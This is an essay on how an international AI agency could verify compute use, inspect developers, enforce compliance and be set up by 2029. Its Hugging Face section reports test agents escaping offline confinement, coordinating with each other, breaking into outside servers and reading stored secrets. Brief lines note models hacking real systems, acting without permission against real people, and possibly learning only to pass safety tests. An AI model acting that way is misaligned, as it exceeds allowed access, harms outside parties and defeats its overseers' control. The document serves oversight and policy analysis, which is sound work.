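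Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but to leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, of which a secret site of 10,000 chips would need only 1%.

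Inspectors can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centres, but the ones it found held only 15% of the chips. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, ran an automated search of satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warned that their 10,000-chip threshold for reliable detection is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that tried hard might hide a larger one.

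Electricity records could help find hidden data centres, because data centres use power at an unusually steady rate. But cryptocurrency mines do too and could be mistaken for them, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. Power companies would also have to cooperate, which they may not do in a country whose government is hiding data centres.

Inspectors can settle many of these doubts by visiting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive. If the agency sent four inspectors to each of 1,000 large data centres for a week twice a year, it would need about 180 full-time inspectors. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and inspecting 20,000 of them on the same schedule would take about 3,600 inspectors. Inspectors would also learn little about what happens between visits. The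 strictest kind of audit, which would combine surprise inspections, laboratory tests of chips and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A developer could show inspectors every chip and still lie about how it used them. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, described three technical ways to check:

- **Security features inside the chips** would keep a record of the work. They could give the clearest picture, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and many existing chips might need replacing.
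- **Network taps**, devices that both sides have examined, would copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors could compare the data with the declared work.
- **Sensors** would measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did in total. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the declared work to see whether they got the same result.

The last method checks a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. An inspector can start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matches the following copy. Suppose the developer divided a run into 10,000 stretches and falsified 3% of them. Repeating 100 stretches, chosen at random, would expose at least one false stretch about 95% of the time, using 1% of the original run's computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would still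 take 1,000 H100s 23 days, so the agency would need a large computer, either its own or one shared with members.

The sensors are needed because repeating the declared work cannot reveal work that the developer left out of the records. If the chips drew full power for 30 days but the records account for only 25, the developer must explain the other five.

Inspectors also need these tools when testing models, because a company could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. They need evidence that links the tested model to the declared training run. Even then, they would have confirmed only that the company followed the rules. Baker and colleagues stressed that somebody still has to work out whether those rules make AI safe.

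Much of this technology is unfinished. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler version, which records all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips through the data centre's outside connection. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but would not help them find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues expected that developers could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress on the methods and experts had tried hard to defeat them.

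### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

While that work continues, the main alternative is to rely on information from people. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the options closest to ready, though they were unsure how well these would work.

A large secret project is much more likely to be reported than a small one. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the agency would have an 87% chance of hearing from at least one of them that year. With 20 employees, the chance would fall to 18%. A government that chose its staff for their loyalty, or threatened their families, could reduce it much further. The agency would therefore need to offer informants a safe way to make contact and somewhere to live afterwards.

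Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected country's consent, but other governments may struggle to check what they report. The intelligence on Iraqi weapons programmes that the United States showed the UN Security Council in 2003 turned out to be wrong. An AI agency could use intelligence reports to decide where to send inspectors, but punishing a country based on those reports alone would be risky.

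### Embedded evaluators as resident inspectors

The closest current equivalent to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and outsiders can't judge those procedures by testing the model alone.

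In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

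This is more independence than METR had shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR under older terms. Those terms allowed Anthropic to block publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

METR's largest assessment so far took 11 weeks, from August to October. Its staff studied internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

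Access to Anthropic's private report made a difference. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two, but conceded in the private report that it might plausibly be higher. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

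However, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and which findings this affected. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

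OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms vary:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
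- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that METR would set its own priorities within that run.
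- **Goodfire** will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Mowshowitz also quotes a condition that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

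An IAEA inspector has a different set of rights:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | IAEA inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | The company's consent | A treaty and an agreement with the state |
| What they can examine | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | The models, records and staff in each agreement | Declared nuclear material and sites, plus other places under some agreements |
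| Who receives the full findings | METR and Anthropic | OpenAI and, for Transluce's work, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The IAEA |
| What the public learns | METR's report, after redactions | The assessors' reports, after redactions | Whatever the IAEA or its member states release |
| What happens after a refusal | METR can say so publicly | Assessors can appeal within OpenAI and say so publicly | The IAEA's board can refer the state to the Security Council |

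IAEA inspectors don't publish anything themselves, so METR has more freedom in that respect. But the inspected state can't remove evidence from their reports to the IAEA, and the people who read those reports don't work for that state. Transluce can give its unredacted findings to a committee independent of OpenAI's management, but that committee belongs to the foundation behind the company.

A global agency could combine the two arrangements. The treaty would oblige companies to give its inspectors the same access to internal records, models and staff as the evaluators. Companies could ask for redactions in the public version, but the agency would get everything. It would have to protect that information extremely well, since a leak could expose a company's most valuable secrets to a rival or a hostile state.

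Even with excellent access, inspectors would still need to settle what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and a model that does well on safety tests may only have learned to pass them. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI inspectors often have to make judgements that other experts could reasonably dispute, which makes it easier for governments to reject unwelcome findings.

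### Making refusal costly

If a government turns inspectors away from a data centre, the agency can't prove that the site broke any rule, because proof would require the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggested treating refusal as a violation in itself, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation.

The agency's members could then respond in several ways:

- **Closing their markets** would hurt a company that sells abroad, but not a state laboratory or a company that keeps its best model to itself.
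- **Cutting off chips** would affect both, and only a few supplier countries would have to take part. But chips that are already in place would keep working. Some proposals would equip them with licences that expire unless somebody renews them, which would make a cut-off much faster. Baker and colleagues wanted several parties to approve the use of any such power, because whoever controlled it could shut down another country's computers.
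- **Restricting trade with non-members** would give countries a reason to join, provided that the members were important enough as customers or suppliers.
- **Wider sanctions**, such as freezing assets, could put pressure on a whole government. They would also harm people who have nothing to do with AI.
- **Referral to the Security Council** could make sanctions binding on every UN member, unless a permanent member used its veto.

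Governments have tried nearly all of these in other fields, with mixed results.

### Trade rules in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, its members banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to those countries. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members. By 2009, every UN member had joined.

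Trade was one of several reasons. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay for it, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Still, the trade rules kept countries that stayed out from taking over the business that members were giving up. Chip supply could play a similar role for AI, because a country outside the agreement would struggle to replace the chips it lost.

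The protocol also shows the limits of trade measures. Its members considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993, they decided this was not feasible, which suggests that import bans on goods designed with forbidden AI may not be feasible either.

When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss a deadline, the other members limited its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. The combination of pressure and money worked, but production did not end until 2000.

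In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But a secret training run releases nothing that a distant laboratory can measure, so an AI agency would have less chance of discovering a violation that its inspectors had missed.

### Public lists of countries that fall short

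The FATF puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a public "grey list", which makes banks and investors more cautious. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can ask its members to take countermeasures against them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

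Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. Insurers, cloud companies and chip suppliers might avoid countries on an AI agency's list, much as banks avoid those on the grey list. This would give the agency influence even if it had no power to impose sanctions. But four years is a long time to wait for a country to fix its supervision of frontier models.

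Listing does little against a government that has already accepted isolation. North Korea has spent more than a decade on the black list without giving up its weapons programme. Politics also affects who is listed. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years its members did not agree to put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. A global AI agency would probably find it even harder to list the United States or China.

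### The IAEA in North Korea and Iran

In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea that suggested the country had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the programme in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following January and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

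The inspectors had done their job, but 13 years passed between the first referral and those sanctions. If enforcement were as slow for AI, a developer with 10,000 H100s could complete about 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP before facing serious consequences.

Iran's case shows that inspections can work when a government gets something in return. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and UN sanctions followed in 2006. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. A government considering an AI agreement will want to know what stops the other side from abandoning it.

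In June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its inspection duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. The attacks may have damaged the programme, but Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

An AI agency could copy the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not block this with their vetoes, but they refused to recognise the sanctions,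 and the procedure could not make them comply.

An AI treaty could apply the same idea on a much shorter timetable. For example:

1. On the day of a refusal, the agency informs all members and asks for an explanation.
2. After three days, deliveries of new chips to the developer stop.
3. After 14 days, members close their markets to the developer's models.
4. After 30 days, the chip ban extends to the developer's whole country, unless its government has admitted the inspectors.

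Each step would take effect automatically unless members voted to block it, and would end once inspectors had access. A developer that refused by mistake would lose little, and one with something to hide could not delay the penalties for months by negotiating. But an automatic penalty might escalate a dispute that diplomats could have settled, so members would need to be able to pause it.

None of these precedents involved forcing a leading power to obey. They suggest pressure works best on countries that depend on trade and have something to gain by complying. The United States and China are less exposed to outside pressure, so an agreement would have to rely more on each expecting that, if it cheated, the other would resume its own projects.

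### Model weights that anyone can download

All these responses depend on the agency still being able to stop the activity it objects to, and the agency can't do that once a developer has published a model's weights. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. Meta got some copies taken down, but the model remained available. Anyone who steals a model's weights and publishes them creates the same problem.

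Penalties are also weaker here. Closing a market does little to a developer that gives its model away, and customs officers can't stop people from downloading it. Members could forbid large websites and cloud companies from hosting the model, which would reduce its commercial use but hardly affect a criminal who needs only a few chips to run it.

Freely downloadable models have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient data abroad, and a country with little money doesn't have to depend on a foreign company's prices or goodwill. They also help independent researchers. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. A ban on all downloadable models would remove these benefits even where the danger is small.

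A developer should have to get the agency's permission before publishing the weights of a frontier model. If the agency wrongly delays a safe model, the developer can publish it later, but no later order can undo the publication of a dangerous one. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the power to order a halt may be enough.

The tests should also be stricter. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and train it further, so testers should try to do both before the agency decides. A waiting period would provide more evidence. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for six months, while the agency studied how people misused it and what new abilities they discovered. Developers of free models would object that six months is a serious delay in such a fast-moving field, and companies that keep their weights private would gain an advantage. The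 agency could reduce both problems by exempting models that add little to what people can already download.

A licence would bind only developers in countries that had joined. If one frontier developer elsewhere published its model's weights, people everywhere could use them, including in countries that had followed every rule. Members could still defend themselves, for example by fixing security flaws before the model spread widely, but they could not restore the situation the agreement was meant to protect.

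## Working out how soon the agency would have to exist

Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, an agency's starting date matters as much as its powers. The argument for having one by the late 2020s rests on three premises:

1. AI systems may be able to cause a disaster by then.
2. An international institution takes years to build.
3. Rules made after those systems exist may come too late.

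### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which a model has to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet, although OpenAI had tried to keep them offline, and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

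The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login details, in OpenAI's own systems. None of this improved their scores, because most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grader would accept.

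OpenAI missed several early signs. One of its teams saw an agent go online without permission in late May, and after a security alert on 27 June, staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, nine days after they got into Hugging Face's servers. An agency that relied on companies to report incidents would have found out even later.

The damage was limited, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

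### Hacking tests on simulated company networks

AISI also measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. By spring 2026, only two models had completed one of its multi-stage attacks on such a network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At that time, AISI had built a weak path into the simulated networks for the models to find.

It then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with a security firm. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results for three OpenAI models:

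| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs is a small sample but strong evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

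The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

AISI has underestimated the pace before. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the three years from January 2027, the tasks would become about 23 times as long at the slower rate and about 200 times as long at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, and it is getting harder to tell. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update on AI capabilities, found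 that this is also getting harder to judge for the abilities that matter for AI research.

The first premise is already partly true for cyberattacks. Models can break into well-built networks cheaply when nobody is defending them. Whether they could soon cause something much worse, such as a loss of human control over AI, depends more on how fast AI research is moving.

### How much time the companies' pauses bought

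Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, and in late August it was still delaying the release of its Astra model. By mid-November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at hacking.

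Anthropic acted without an incident of its own to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

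One outside estimate suggests that waiting periods gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

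These calculations assume that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, so they may not persuade someone who doubts that. But a pause by one company is also fragile simply because the company can end it whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. An agency could provide that pacing only if it already existed.

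### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The laboratories disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

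The best outside evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, as Lorica reported. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend in the next year.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but by how much is still very uncertain. The estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and most of the tasks it is based on have clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

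### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

METR's estimate led some forecasters to bring their forecasts sharply forward within days, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the AI Futures Project, and Jurkovic (2026) in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Anthropic's staff already had high expectations when the company surveyed them in August for *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

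A broader panel gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
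|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of respondents expect it by 2030 |
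| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals, as defined above | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

The institute's medians apply only if the milestone comes this century, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. In that case, the experts gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039, so the overall chance by that date is roughly 20%.

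Part of the gap comes from the different milestones. AI could automate AI research long before it could do the work of every architect and judge, and an agency concerned with disasters has more reason to care about the first milestone. Somebody could therefore accept the 2050 median and still want an agency by 2030.

Neither group has a perfect record. In April, the institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

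The AI Futures Project has overestimated the pace of AI progress and, if METR is right, has since underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in their well-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But even the fastest of the project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied for November.

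The new short forecasts also share a weakness in their reliance on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which mostly pointed to 2027 or 2028, but the report influenced their conclusions most. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the methods would be wrong at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected the revisions other forecasters made after the report and noted that many sceptics remained.

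Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to retrain its doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

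This argument is strong for jobs and economic growth but weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to reorganise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone there having to adopt them. The point about checkable tasks still applies, since hacking tests and METR's evidence both consist largely of such tasks.

The first premise is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence supports preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear before 2030, but not predicting that they will.

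### How long earlier agreements took

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Earlier agreements also took a long time. The table shows how many calendar months each one took to get from a formal proposal to working rules or powers, or the nearest equivalent, and when a process starting in January 2027 would reach that point at the same pace.

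| Agreement or body | Period counted | Months | Finish, starting in January 2027 | Latest start to finish in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | From the expert report of September 2024 to the panel's first findings in July 2026 | 22 | November 2028 | February 2028 |
| IAEA | From President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the start of its statute in July 1957 | 43 | August 2030 | May 2026 |
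| Montreal Protocol | From the decision to seek limits in March 1985 to the first limits in July 1989 | 52 | May 2031 | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | From the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its powers over model developers in August 2026 | 64 | May 2032 | August 2024 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | From a US draft in April 1984 to the start of the convention in April 1997 | 156 | January 2040 | December 2016 |

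Only the UN panel's pace would produce an agency before 2030, and that panel can't give orders. At the IAEA's pace, the agency would be eight months too late. Even that estimate is optimistic, because most IAEA inspections depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect only in 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of starting point. Formal talks on the text of the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, and the first limits applied 31 months later. An AI agreement that kept to that pace would be working by August 2029. But the ozone negotiators already had a general convention and years of scientific discussion to build on.

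There has been some preparation for an AI agency too. By December 2026, 43 months had passed since OpenAI's leaders proposed an AI version of the IAEA, as long as it took to create the IAEA itself.

The table also gives too optimistic a picture, because all five of its examples eventually succeeded. It omits the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which has not taken effect after 30 years. The second premise is the best supported of the three.

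### Whether later rules would be too late

A late start does more harm when the damage is irreversible. If a company uses a biased model to screen job applicants, a later law can end the practice and require compensation for the people rejected, but no law can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

Abilities also spread quickly from the best models to open models, which anyone can download. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the best models' latest jumps in ability.

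Many people who build advanced AI want the tools for slowing it to exist in advance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One signatory added that people should build these tools before they need them.

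One good reply to the claim that later rules would be too late is that they could still help a great deal. Companies can fix security flaws after an attack, and an agency created in 2032 could still license the models of 2033. Another good reply is that an agency might be too late even if governments started immediately. Jurkovic argues that, on very short timelines, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause within 6 to 12 months. He therefore prioritizes a Californian law and pressure on AI companies over slower projects, and would turn to Washington only after a much worse incident.

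The size of the gap supports him. If AI could replace human AI researchers at the end of 2027, an agency built at the IAEA's pace would not exist until 32 months after that. This gap is nearly eight times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day waiting period.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts more weight on diplomacy. He thinks that learning to control superintelligent AI will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that a slowdown in one country is not enough. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement.

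An agency is therefore most useful if the danger arrives after the agency starts work but before governments would have created one anyway. So a start in 2027 would matter most if the danger arrives in the early 2030s. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, companies and national governments will have to deal with it largely on their own.

### Working backward from December 2029

An agency that was to have working powers by the end of 2029 would have 36 months from January 2027. One way to divide them is this:

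| Deadline | What has to be finished | Fast precedent |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Governments agree on a treaty and sign it | Montreal Protocol: 9 months of formal talks |
| December 2028 | Enough states ratify the treaty for it to take effect | IAEA: 9 months after states approved its statute |
| December 2029 | The agency has staff, secure laboratories and usable powers, and members have passed the necessary laws | EU AI Act: 12 months from developers' duties to the power to enforce them |

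The three precedents add up to 30 months, so the schedule is conceivable. But no single agreement in the earlier table was that fast at every step, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months for the second step alone. The EU also already had a Commission to handle enforcement.

Governments can save time by applying a treaty before they have all ratified it, a practice called provisional application. Syria did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under the threat of American air strikes. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria. Under an AI treaty, signatories could let the agency test models while their parliaments were still debating ratification.

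Provisional application would give the agency a weaker legal basis than ratification. A state can usually end provisional application by giving notice, and a company could argue in court that no parliament had approved the order against it. Russia signed an energy treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. Shareholders of the oil company Yukos won about $50 billion from Russia under the treaty in 2014, and the two sides then spent more than a decade in court, partly over whether the treaty's provisional application bound Russia.

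An interim secretariat can hire and train people while ratification continues. A preparatory commission did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1993, so inspections could begin within weeks of the convention taking effect in 1997. Another commission has built a worldwide sensor network for the nuclear test ban treaty, and the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But that treaty has never taken effect, so nobody can use its right to inspect a suspected test site. An AI secretariat could likewise have excellent evaluators but no right to enter a laboratory.

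A third shortcut is to build on organisations that already exist. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments used the IAEA to adopt a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. The convention only required states to report accidents, which is far easier to accept than an order to stop. Similar organisations are starting to form for AI. AISI and its American counterpart have jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and an international network of testing institutes met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common methods. But China did not help found the network, so an agency built on it might look like a Western project.

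These shortcuts work best for the tasks that need the least authority. Governments could probably be sharing tests and incident reports by 2028, but binding halt orders would still depend on ratification and national laws.

### Guterres's appeal for a framework within a year

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to move even faster and develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) listed possible starting points, including agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements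 for oversight.

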